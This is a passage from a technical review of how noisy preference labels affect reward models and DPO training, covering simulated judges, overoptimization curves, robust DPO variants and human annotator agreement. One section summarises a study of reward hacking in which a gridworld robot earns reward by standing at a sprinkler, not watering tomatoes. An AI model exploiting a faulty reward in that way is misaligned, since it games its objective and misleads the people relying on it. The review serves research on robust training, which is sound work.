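With temperature noise, the filter removes 31 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, which halves both the dataset and its error rate. Uniform flips are equally common on wide and narrow gaps, so filtering shrinks the dataset without changing its error rate.

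The uniform flips also act as a control for the filter, and the filter didn't help with them. If training on wide gaps were an advantage in itself, whatever the labels, it should have helped there too. The lower error rate is therefore the more likely explanation.

Filtering helps less as the judge gets worse. The confidence formula always uses a temperature of 1, but the judge with a 40% error rate has a temperature of 3.9 on summaries. On a pair with a nominal confidence of 80%, that judge is right only 59% of the time. By the same calculation, filtering reduces its error rate from 40% to 34%. Even so, a six-point reduction can make a large difference where the curve is steepest.

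A very strict filter, with a threshold of 99%, hurt performance for every type of error. On summaries, it would keep only about 3% of the pairs, which is too few to train on no matter how good the labels are.

Real annotation has no gold gap to filter by. If the gap were known, filtering would be unnecessary, because the gap's sign would give the right label for every pair. The confidence has to come from an imperfect source instead, such as a trained reward model or a vote among several models. A reward model trained on the same faulty labels may be confident where it is wrong. The filtering result is therefore an upper limit on what this kind of cleaning can do.

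### Temperature sweeps with other learners

Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a judge set to different temperatures, using 40,000 labels for each model. A 2-billion-parameter language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a three-layer network or a set of decision trees learned to score the embeddings. The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-500 sampling and measured how far the chosen answers beat the language model's average in gold reward.

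They used rationality constants of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5 and 10, which correspond to temperatures from 2 down to 0.1, and reported error rates from 38% down to 5%. These end points suggest the gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The short calibration formula then gives error rates of roughly 39%, 35%, 30%, 14%, 9% and 4%. By this estimate, none of the judges had an error rate between 14% and 30%, where many human datasets probably fall. Their finding that Bradley-Terry models beat the rival classifier below a 10% error rate depends on two of the six judges, so the crossover point is uncertain.

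A separate set of runs kept the rationality constant at 1 and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifier beat the Bradley-Terry model at every size. Sun and colleagues also varied quantity and quality together, which comes close to the control with a smaller clean dataset. Readers can compare 5,000 labels from the most accurate judge with 40,000 from the default judge, which errs about 30% of the time. Sun and colleagues report these results only in charts, so readers can see which dataset works better but not precisely how many noisy labels match one accurate label.

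The temperature sweep in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a learner that collects labels in rounds. A robot must water every tomato in a small grid, but the faulty reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In each round, the judge compares the robot's current behavior with that of a reference robot that waters only some of the tomatoes. The learner then corrects the reward function, and the robot trains on the corrected version.

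Two features of this method could make wrong labels harmful. First, when a label contradicts the faulty reward function, the training loss favors lowering the losing behavior's score over raising the winner's. If the reward function was right about that pair and the label was wrong, the correction lowers the score of the better behavior. Second, the robot then trains on the damaged reward, which changes the behavior the judge sees in the next round.

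The method did no worse at a temperature of 1.1 but was harmed at 2. The sweep covered only a handful of temperatures on one toy task, so it can't show where between those two values the method starts to fail. The paper also doesn't give the error rate at each temperature, so readers can't plot its results on the same axis as Gao, Alon and Metzler's.

| Study | Judge's errors | What learned from the labels | Measure |
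|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | 5% to 50%, three types | language model trained by DPO | win rate against the starting model |
| Sun and colleagues | 5% to 38%, temperature | small reward models on embeddings | gain in gold reward, best of 500 |
| *Repairing Reward Functions* | temperatures from 1 to 2 | correction to a faulty reward function | gold reward in a gridworld |
| Aouad and colleagues | none or 33.6%, temperature | reward models of up to 4 billion parameters | highest gain in gold reward, best of up to 8,192 |

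### More labels from a noisy judge

Aouad and colleagues asked in September 2026 how the gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, and whether label noise changes the pattern. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model judged answers from a 4-billion-parameter language model. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 answers and split them into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on increasingly large portions of this dataset, starting with 600 comparisons.

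The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They had the proxy pick the best of N answers, tried many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried tilting, which gives each answer a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score and approximates what reinforcement learning with a drift penalty would achieve.

Their theory predicts that the highest gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, with √(log M) rising by 40% as M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. In each setting, they fitted a straight line in √(log M) to the gains of ten proxies and reported R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

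| Proxy | Selection method | R², no noise | R², 33.6% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | best of N | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | best of N | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion | tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The pattern held with noisy labels, but the fit was looser. The formula log M fitted the smaller proxy about as well, at 0.954 for best of N, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The data do rule out much faster growth, since lines in √M and M reached only 0.775 and 0.537 in the same setting.

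R² is a poor measure of damage because the fitted line can have any height and slope, so noise could halve every gain and leave R² unchanged. R² can also fall for reasons other than noise. It was 0.972 for a 4-billion-parameter proxy trained on perfect labels, close to the figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy trained on noisy ones. A better measure is how much the noisy judge reduces gold reward at each M, but Aouad and colleagues show gold reward levels only as plotted curves. Their result is good evidence that noisy labels keep improving gold reward at a slow and similar rate, but weak evidence about the size of the loss.

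The formula suggests why the loss might be modest. If the gain is proportional to √(log M) and noise makes 300,000 labels only as useful as 30,000 clean ones, the gain falls by about 10%. This assumes that noise acts like a shortage of labels, which is plausible for errors that average out but wrong for systematic ones.

The mathematical guarantee from Aouad and colleagues relies on a different way of collecting comparisons than the experiment uses. In the proof, the judge compares about √(2M) answers with one another, where M is the number of comparisons, and each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. At 300,000 comparisons, that means 774 answers with 773 comparisons each, so random errors largely average out. In the experiment, each answer appears in only one pair, so any averaging has to happen inside the network as it learns from similar answers. The proof is also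 loose at this scale, because with gaps as narrow as the experiment's error rate implies, its limit on the reward lost to noise is hundreds of times the standard deviation of the gold rewards. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the predicted pattern needs more comparisons to emerge cleanly when labels are noisy.

The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the growth may therefore come from seeing more kinds of question, and the experiment doesn't show how useful 300,000 noisy comparisons on a few prompts would be.

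### Overoptimization

Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best N and reported its value there. A developer without the gold reward may go past the best point into overoptimization, where the gold reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization with error-free labels, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, so an experimenter needs to find out whether label errors make it start earlier or go further.

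A less accurate proxy can reduce the gain in gold reward without making the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Picking the best of 500 answers by proxy score gains about 1.5 standard deviations of gold reward, compared with 3 for a perfect proxy, and the gain keeps rising as the number of answers grows. The gold reward falls only if the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse than those with slightly lower ones. A proxy that has learned to reward one bad feature can produce this pattern, because a search through thousands of answers will find the one with the most of that feature.

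For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the rise and fall with a formula that has two fitted constants, a and b:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The curve is R = d(a − b log d), where R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Its slope, a − b − b log d, is zero at the peak, where d = exp(a/b − 1) and the gain is b times d. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where d is 2.72 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value there.

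An invented example shows how noise could move the peak. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.4 with clean labels, so the gain peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. If a noisy judge lowers a to 0.8 without changing b, the gain peaks at 1.09, at a KL divergence of 7.4. An experimenter who trains one model on each judge's labels to a divergence of 20 would measure gains of 1.79 and 0.90, and conclude that noise had halved the benefit. Stopping the second model at 7.4 would have recovered part of the loss.

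An experiment on label noise should therefore vary both the error rate and how hard the system optimizes, and report the full curve for each error rate. For best-of-N sampling this takes little extra compute, because the same scored answers can be reused for every N. The KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.6 for the best of 4, 5.2 for the best of 500 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. Sun and colleagues tested only N = 500. Their noisy reward models may have done worse because they were worse at every N, or because 500 was already beyond the N at which they performed best.

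The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a clear pattern for size but a less clear one for the amount of data, a gap that Aouad and colleagues set out to fill. Based on their theory, they recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping short of this loses some of the available reward, while going much further risks overoptimization.

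DPO doesn't use a proxy, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula above also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, though, so the fit doesn't single out one formula. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

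This bears on Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that a stronger drift penalty generally didn't help models trained on noisy labels. If the noise had hurt their models mainly by causing earlier overoptimization, a stronger penalty should have helped. One possible explanation is that the original penalty weight of 0.5 already kept the models close to their starting point. Another is that the noise lowered the whole curve of gold reward against KL divergence, in which case stopping earlier gains nothing. Plotting that curve at each error rate would distinguish the two.

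The type of label error could matter more for overoptimization than for an average win rate. Sun and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* as earlier work with noisy labels, and contrast their gap-dependent errors with noise injected at random. Random flips reverse clear-cut pairs more often than temperature noise does, so they can train the proxy to give a terrible answer a high score. The overoptimization curve may therefore look worse with random flips than with temperature noise at the same error rate.

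Training length can matter even when the labels seem good enough. The paper with the tomato experiment also repaired reward functions for traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, using labels from a judge at T = 1. It then trained new systems on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the gold reward eventually fell in the insulin task.

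## Testing methods that correct for bad labels

With a simulated judge, an experimenter can flip some labels, train with a method meant to correct for them, and measure how much of the lost performance the method recovers. Many recent methods are variants of DPO that change the training loss. Each relies on an assumption about the errors and tends to do best when the flips match that assumption.

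### Corrections that use a single flip rate

Let d be the fitted gap on a pair, which is the reward the model in training gives the labeled winner minus the reward it gives the loser. DPO's loss on the pair is −log σ(d), written below as loss(reported). With the label turned round it would be −log σ(−d), or loss(reversed). Three corrections combine the two using an assumed flip rate ε:

- Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the label: (1 − ε)·loss(reported) + ε·loss(reversed)
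- Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, removes the average effect of the flips: [(1 − ε)·loss(reported) − ε·loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)
- The exact likelihood uses the probability of seeing the reported label after a possible flip: −log[(1 − ε)·σ(d) + ε·σ(−d)]

For a pair with a fitted gap of 2, loss(reported) is 0.127 and loss(reversed) is 2.127. With a flip rate of 20%, the cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527, and the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540.

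The rDPO loss can be negative on a single label, but its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the clean label favors the same answer as the fitted gap. The rDPO loss is −0.540 when the label is unflipped and 2.794 when it is flipped, so the average is 0.127, the same as the loss on the clean label. This holds at every fitted gap, so with enough data rDPO has the same optimum as DPO on clean labels. However, the rDPO loss varies more from label to label, because the formula divides by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 at 20% flips and only 0.2 at 40%.

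cDPO doesn't undo the flips. If A would win every clean label, it wins 80% of the flipped ones, and plain DPO fits a gap of 1.39. cDPO then treats each of those labels as only 80% reliable, so it fits a win rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, or a gap of 0.75. In effect it flips the labels a second time. Its advantage is that the loss on any single label is lowest at a finite gap (1.39 here), so the network has no incentive to keep widening the gap on a wrong label that it has memorized. One would expect cDPO to help when training runs long enough for memorizing to be a problem and to hurt when it doesn't.

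The corrections also differ in how strongly a label pushes the fitted gap in its own direction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this push. At a 20% flip rate, they produce the following values.

| Fitted gap for the reported winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
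| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

DPO's gradient is largest on the labels that most contradict the model, which are the most likely to be wrong. rDPO adds a constant 1/3 to the size of that gradient at every gap, so its loss on a stored label keeps falling as the gap widens in that label's favor. Under the exact likelihood, a label that contradicts a wide fitted gap has almost no effect. Christiano and colleagues used the same likelihood for their reward model.

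### A separate weight for each comparison

A single flip rate treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. Robotics researchers had already tried to find the wrong ones. *RIME* (2024) belongs to a family of methods that, according to Xu and colleagues, use the training loss to identify clean labels. The idea is that a network learns general patterns before it memorizes wrong labels, so a label with a high loss early in training is suspect.

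Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, keep every label but give each one a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. Their method, RW-DPO, sets the probability of the reported label to

w·σ(d) + (1 − w)·σ(−d)

At w = 1 this is plain DPO. At w = 0.5 the probability is one half regardless of the fitted gap, so the model learns nothing from the pair. At w = 0 the model trains on the reversed label. Using w = 1 − ε for every pair gives the exact likelihood.

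With a free weight on each pair, the fit could explain away any label, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for moving a weight below 1. The penalty levels off, which keeps the cost of a full reversal finite. Training alternates between the weights and the language model:

1. Train with plain DPO to get a first set of fitted gaps.
2. Divide the gaps by their typical spread. Gaps widen as training goes on, and without this step more and more labels would look suspect.
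3. Keep w at 1 unless the fitted gap contradicts the label by more than a chosen number of spreads. Past that cutoff, lower w as the contradiction grows.
4. Train further with the new weights, then return to step 2.

PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, also starts from standardized gaps. A fixed formula turns each gap into probabilities that the label is correct, that it is flipped, or that the pair is really a tie, and the method mixes the losses for the three cases. The method therefore trains partly on the reversed label for every pair.

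### Random flips on a language model

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues compared these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. For 2,000 prompts, a separate reward model then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the flips did no net harm. The table shows averages over three seeds after two passes through the data.

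| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered most of DPO's loss at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%, even though random flips at a known rate are exactly what it assumes. cDPO did worse than no correction at all, as one would expect if it shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

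The two methods that give each comparison its own weight stayed above 53% at every flip rate. Other results in the paper don't fit well with the idea that these methods did so by identifying the flipped labels and canceling their effect.

Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. After one pass through the data, RW-DPO (with a lower cutoff) scored 48.8% without flips and DPO scored 37.8%, against the same two-pass reference. With 30% of labels flipped, they scored 31.6% and 26.4%. RW-DPO's score fell steeply, and its lead shrank from 11 points to 5. PLC-DPO showed the same pattern. Part of the advantage must come from something other than undoing the injected flips. The methods may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, and the weights may also change how fast the model learns.

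Luo and colleagues also checked which labels the methods corrected. RW-DPO lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the clean ones. Only 24% of the labels it marked down were flipped when the flip rate was 10%, and about half were when the rate was 30%. With the settings they chose, no weight could fall below 0.54, so the method could come close to ignoring a label but could not reverse one. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, and spread it over clean and flipped pairs as evenly as chance would (judging by its formula applied to the final model). It still matched RW-DPO's win rate, so its success here doesn't seem to have come from telling flipped labels from clean ones.

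### What one label can reveal

RW-DPO's modest hit rate is partly unavoidable. Suppose someone knows the true gap Δ on a pair, sees one label from a judge at T = 1, and has to guess whether the experimenter flipped it. Both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to guess "flipped" when the label contradicts the gap, and it can fail in two ways:

- The experimenter left the label alone, but the judge had picked the worse answer.
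- The experimenter flipped the label, but the judge had picked the worse answer, so the flip made the label right.

Either way the guess is wrong only if the judge erred, which has probability

σ(−|Δ|) = 1 / (1 + exp(|Δ|))

Luo and colleagues prove that no rule can do better. The error is 38% at a gap of 0.5, 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4. At other temperatures, |Δ|/T replaces |Δ|, so a higher temperature makes flips harder to spot. A real method does worse because it has to estimate the gap from the same faulty labels.

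Flips are also rarer than the 50% rate this calculation assumes. If 10% of 1,000 labels on pairs with a gap of 2 are flipped, about 107 of the 900 unflipped labels contradict the gap because the judge erred, and about 88 of the 100 flipped labels contradict it. A label that contradicts the gap is therefore more likely to be the judge's own mistake than a flip. A flip becomes the more likely explanation only when the gap exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. This threshold is 2.20 at a 10% flip rate.

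Recovering every flip in a large dataset is infeasible. Luo and colleagues show that full recovery requires gaps of around log n, where n is the number of labels. For 19,852 labels, that is 9.9, which at T = 1 means the judge would get even the closest pair wrong only about once in 20,000 tries. These limits apply when each pair has one label, and repeated labels make more precise detection possible.

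Detection works well when only clear-cut pairs have flipped labels. Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons in which the gold reward was a weighted sum of known features, then flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5. They tuned every method on clean validation labels.

| Method | Flips found | Clean labels flagged | Share of flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
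| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Discarding the worst-fitting labels | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

With the minimum gap lowered to 1.5, RW-DPO found 70% of the flips. Simply throwing out the worst-fitting labels did about as well at every threshold, so experiments on clear-cut flips should include it as a baseline.

### Flips that follow a pattern

The same simulation setup shows which errors the corrections fix and which remain. Luo and colleagues compared the fitted feature weights with the true ones in two ways. The relative error is the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the length of the true weights. The angle between them measures only how far the fit is from the right direction, regardless of length. The table averages results over flip rates from 10% to 40%, with the angles converted to degrees.

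| Method | Random flips: relative error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: relative error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.16 | 9° | 0.17 | 9° |
| DPO | 0.63 | 22° | 0.67 | 34° |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 34° |
| Exact likelihood | 0.39 | 21° | 0.53 | 33° |
| PLC-DPO | 0.39 | 22° | 0.54 | 33° |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 22° | 0.53 | 32° |

Under random flips, the corrections reduced the relative error by more than a third but left the angle about the same. Flips shrink the fitted gaps, and the corrections restore them to the right size. Only the angle affects how the fit ranks answers, so the corrections would have barely helped best-of-N sampling. The angle is larger than with clean labels because flipped labels carry less information, and more labels would reduce it.

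For the last two columns, the researchers concentrated the flips on pairs that scored high on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With normally distributed features, this did no more harm than random flips. With skewed features, it biased the fitted direction for every method, and more labels of the same kind would not remove the bias. At a flip rate of 40%, every method was off by at least 58°, and none improved on plain DPO.

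The paper illustrates why with an extreme case, in which the flips fall on exactly the pairs that a rival set of weights would rank the other way. The labels then look almost the same as accurate labels from a judge who holds the rival preferences, so DPO learns the rival weights. RW-DPO starts from the DPO fit and stays near it because few labels look suspicious there.

A similar failure occurs in language models. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preference data, flipping labels either at random or by length to favor shorter answers. They compared DPO with Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand the worst plausible noise, and with their own method, geometric anchoring. Geometric anchoring moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the average fitted gap in a batch, then gives less weight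 to pairs whose gap shrinks a lot. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | Geometric anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% at random | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 20% at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 30% at random | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| 40% at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10% by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
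| 20% by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% by length | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips, but with 20% of labels flipped by length, it scored 5 points below DPO and slightly below a coin toss. A plausible reason is that "shorter wins" is an easy pattern to learn, and once a model has learned it, the correct labels are the ones that don't fit its predictions. Geometric anchoring did better, but at 40% it only tied with DPO. Unlike DPO, it also measures reward per token, which may matter when the flips depend on length.

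FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, tackles patterned flips by predicting a separate flip probability for each pair and putting it into the exact likelihood. A logistic regression makes this prediction from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the rewards that the language model gives them. Training starts with the language model alone, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

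The results for FA-DPO look very strong. On HH Golden, a dataset with wide quality gaps, a 1-billion-parameter model trained by DPO ranked 98.9% of test pairs correctly without flips and 58.6% with 40% of labels flipped. FA-DPO scored 99.6% without flips and 98.8% with 40% flipped. On UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, FA-DPO scored 70.8%, compared with 51.9% for DPO.

However, the test suited the method unusually well. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of answer features, flipping every pair whose score passed a threshold, and FA-DPO also fitted a logistic model. They restricted FA-DPO's model to length features so that it would not match the flip rule perfectly, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities. They also removed UltraFeedback pairs with small score differences before adding flips, which excluded many of the pairs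 on which a flip is hardest to detect.

A judge that consistently prefers long answers would be a harder test. FA-DPO's features don't change when the two answers are swapped, so it can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that the errors favor the longer answer.

### Temperature noise and token weights

All the flips so far were added after the judge had chosen. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, also tested labels from a high-temperature judge. They trained on safety-related dialogues at a 40% noise level and used a GPT model to score the results. DPO's win rate was 53% with either uniform flips or temperature noise. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO fell from 8.4 points with uniform flips to 5.0 with temperature noise, and PORT's lead fell from 12.5 to 9.0. The detection limit may explain these smaller leads, because temperature errors fall mostly on close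 pairs, where a single label is least informative.

PORT weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs, on the grounds that a rejected answer can contain good passages and a preferred one can contain errors. For each position t in the two answers, it ranks the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens among all the tokens in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

weight = γ · exp(−ρ · (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

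A rejected token with an unexpectedly high probability therefore reduces the weight at its position. Anyone reimplementing PORT should use this formula, because the one in the caption of the paper's overview diagram lacks the minus sign and would increase the weight instead.

The main experiments used γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. Multiplying every token's contribution by 1.5 is the same as running DPO with a β 1.5 times as large. Showing that the gain comes from choosing the right tokens therefore requires a comparison with DPO at that larger β.

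The paper also makes it less clear how well the older corrections work. Here are win rates from three papers at a 30% flip rate. Each row uses a different judge and opponent, so win rates can only be compared within a row.

| Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, random flips | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Zhu, Wei and colleagues, random flips, 7-billion-parameter model | 56.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
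| Xu and colleagues, patterned flips, UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, patterned flips, HH Golden | 21.1% | 37.8% | 58.1% |

cDPO does worse than DPO in one test and better in the other three, while rDPO ranges from clearly best to clearly worst. Differences in training may explain some of this. In Luo and colleagues' setup, a second pass through clean data raised DPO's win rate by 12 points, so the model was still far from finished and cDPO's smaller gaps may have held it back. In a setup where DPO has begun to memorize wrong labels, the same restraint would help. A single test is too little evidence to call either correction good or bad.

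### Checking a claimed remedy

An experimenter should first check that the judge makes the kind of error the correction assumes. A common mistake is to give rDPO or the exact likelihood the judge's error rate instead of its flip rate. Suppose a judge at T = 1 has an error rate of 25% and no flips. Setting ε to 0.25 assumes that no answer can win more than 75% of its labels. But when two answers' rewards differ by 2, the better one wins 88% of the labels, and the loss has no finite minimum. Plain Bradley-Terry training handles this judge correctly, up to the scale of the rewards.

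Overestimating a real flip rate has the same effect. With 10% flips, the better answer in that pair wins 80.5% of its labels. Assuming a rate of 20% makes the fitted gap infinite, while assuming 5% gives a gap of 1.65, below the true 2. Since developers with human labels don't know the flip rate, a test should include wrong assumed rates as well as the true one, and it should also include unflipped labels. In Luo and colleagues' simulations without flips, DPO had a relative error of 0.16, RW-DPO 0.18, the exact likelihood 0.31 and rDPO 0.45.

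Tuning on clean labels is a less obvious form of help. Those simulations tuned every method on a validation set containing 20% of the comparisons, all with clean labels. Training directly on those clean labels is a natural baseline, since a developer who had them could simply do that.

Which method looks best can depend on how the results are scored. In Luo and colleagues' language model experiments with 30% of the labels flipped, cDPO ranked the most test pairs correctly (66.9%) but had the lowest win rate, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO ranked the fewest correctly (about 61%) but had the highest win rates. The win rates came from a reward model that had not produced the training labels. Where its rankings differ from those in the dataset, a method that partly ignores the labels may get a higher win rate for that reason alone. Using the same gold reward to label the pairs and score the results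 avoids this problem.

Reward models and AI judges can also favor longer answers. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20% of the labels flipped at random and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Geometric anchoring beat Dr. DPO by 29.9% to 23.3% on raw win rate, but by only 27.8% to 27.4% after adjusting for answer length.

A method can score higher than DPO on noisy labels without being more robust to noise. When random flips rose from 0% to 40%, geometric anchoring lost 7.0 points of ranking accuracy and DPO lost 6.3, so geometric anchoring stayed ahead because it had scored higher on clean labels. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 20% random flips lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 7.9 points for geometric anchoring and by 7.0 for SimPO, a related method without the anchoring step. Reporting each method's drop from its own clean-label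 result separates resistance to bad labels from a general improvement in training.

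## Comparing simulated judges with real people

Experimenters need a human error rate to make a simulated judge err as often as people do. They cannot measure this rate directly for most written answers, because those answers have no gold reward. They usually substitute the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same pair. An agreement rate of 75% does not mean that 25% of the labels are wrong.

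### From agreement rate to error rate

Suppose two annotators want the same thing and each errs independently at rate e. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², and when both are wrong, with probability e². Adding the two gives

agreement = 1 − 2e + 2e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 75% of the time, the error rate e for each is 14.6%. Flipping 25% of a perfect judge's labels to imitate them would make the judge too unreliable, because two such judges would agree only 62.5% of the time.

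The formula gives every pair the same error rate, which suits uniform flips. Temperature noise puts most errors on close pairs, so annotators agree on nearly all the easy ones, and the same agreement rate allows more errors in total. If the gaps are roughly normal with standard deviation s, two steps give the matching temperature:

ρ = cos(π × (1 − agreement))

T ≈ s · √(1/ρ − 1) / 1.70

Here ρ is the correlation between the gaps the two annotators perceive, and the angle is in radians. At 75% agreement, ρ is 0.71 and T is 0.38·s, which gives an error rate of 18%.

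Human agreement varies a lot with the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with at least three labels per pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The comparisons included only the two best reports on each question, so a dataset with some obvious pairs would probably show more agreement. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the report pairs, but this adds very little information because the unanimous rate for three people can be calculated from the pairwise rate. When three people split over two reports, exactly one of the three pairs of people agrees.

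In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) quote higher agreement rates from earlier work, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

| Task | Agreement | Error rate if equal on all pairs | Error rate under temperature noise |
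|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (older) | 76% | 14% | 17% |
| General instructions (older) | 73% | 16% | 20% |
| Research reports | 71% | 17% | 21% |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 33% | 36% |

The same arithmetic limits how well any model can score against human labels. If 14.6% of labels are wrong, a model that always picks the better answer matches only about 85% of them. It would also agree with a person more often than another person does. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model judge agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because a majority vote removes some of the errors. A fairer test took one person out of the pool and scored both that person and the model against everyone else. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

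Human datasets also contain errors before any labels are flipped. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and their reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. If 14.6% of the original labels were wrong, the flips raised the true error rate to about 36%.

### Error or difference of taste

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 14.6% of people have the opposite preference on a pair. Two people drawn at random are both in the majority 72.9% of the time and both in the minority 2.1% of the time, so they agree 75% of the time. Annotators who share one preference but err 14.6% of the time agree at the same rate.

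Asking the same people again tells the two populations apart. Annotators who err at random repeat their own earlier label only 75% of the time, while people with fixed tastes repeat it every time. Real annotators probably fall in between, and if every pair is alike, the two causes combine as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × retest − 1) × (2 × shared taste − 1)

where "retest" is how often people repeat their own label and "shared taste" is how often two people have the same underlying preference. With 75% agreement and a retest rate of 85%, shared taste comes out at 86%. The formula for e then gives an error rate of 8.2% and a minority of 7.7%, so about half of the apparent error is really a difference of taste. An experimenter should simulate the errors with temperature or flips, and the minority with a second gold reward.

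In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was weak, however. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Most of that disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people, though the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference.

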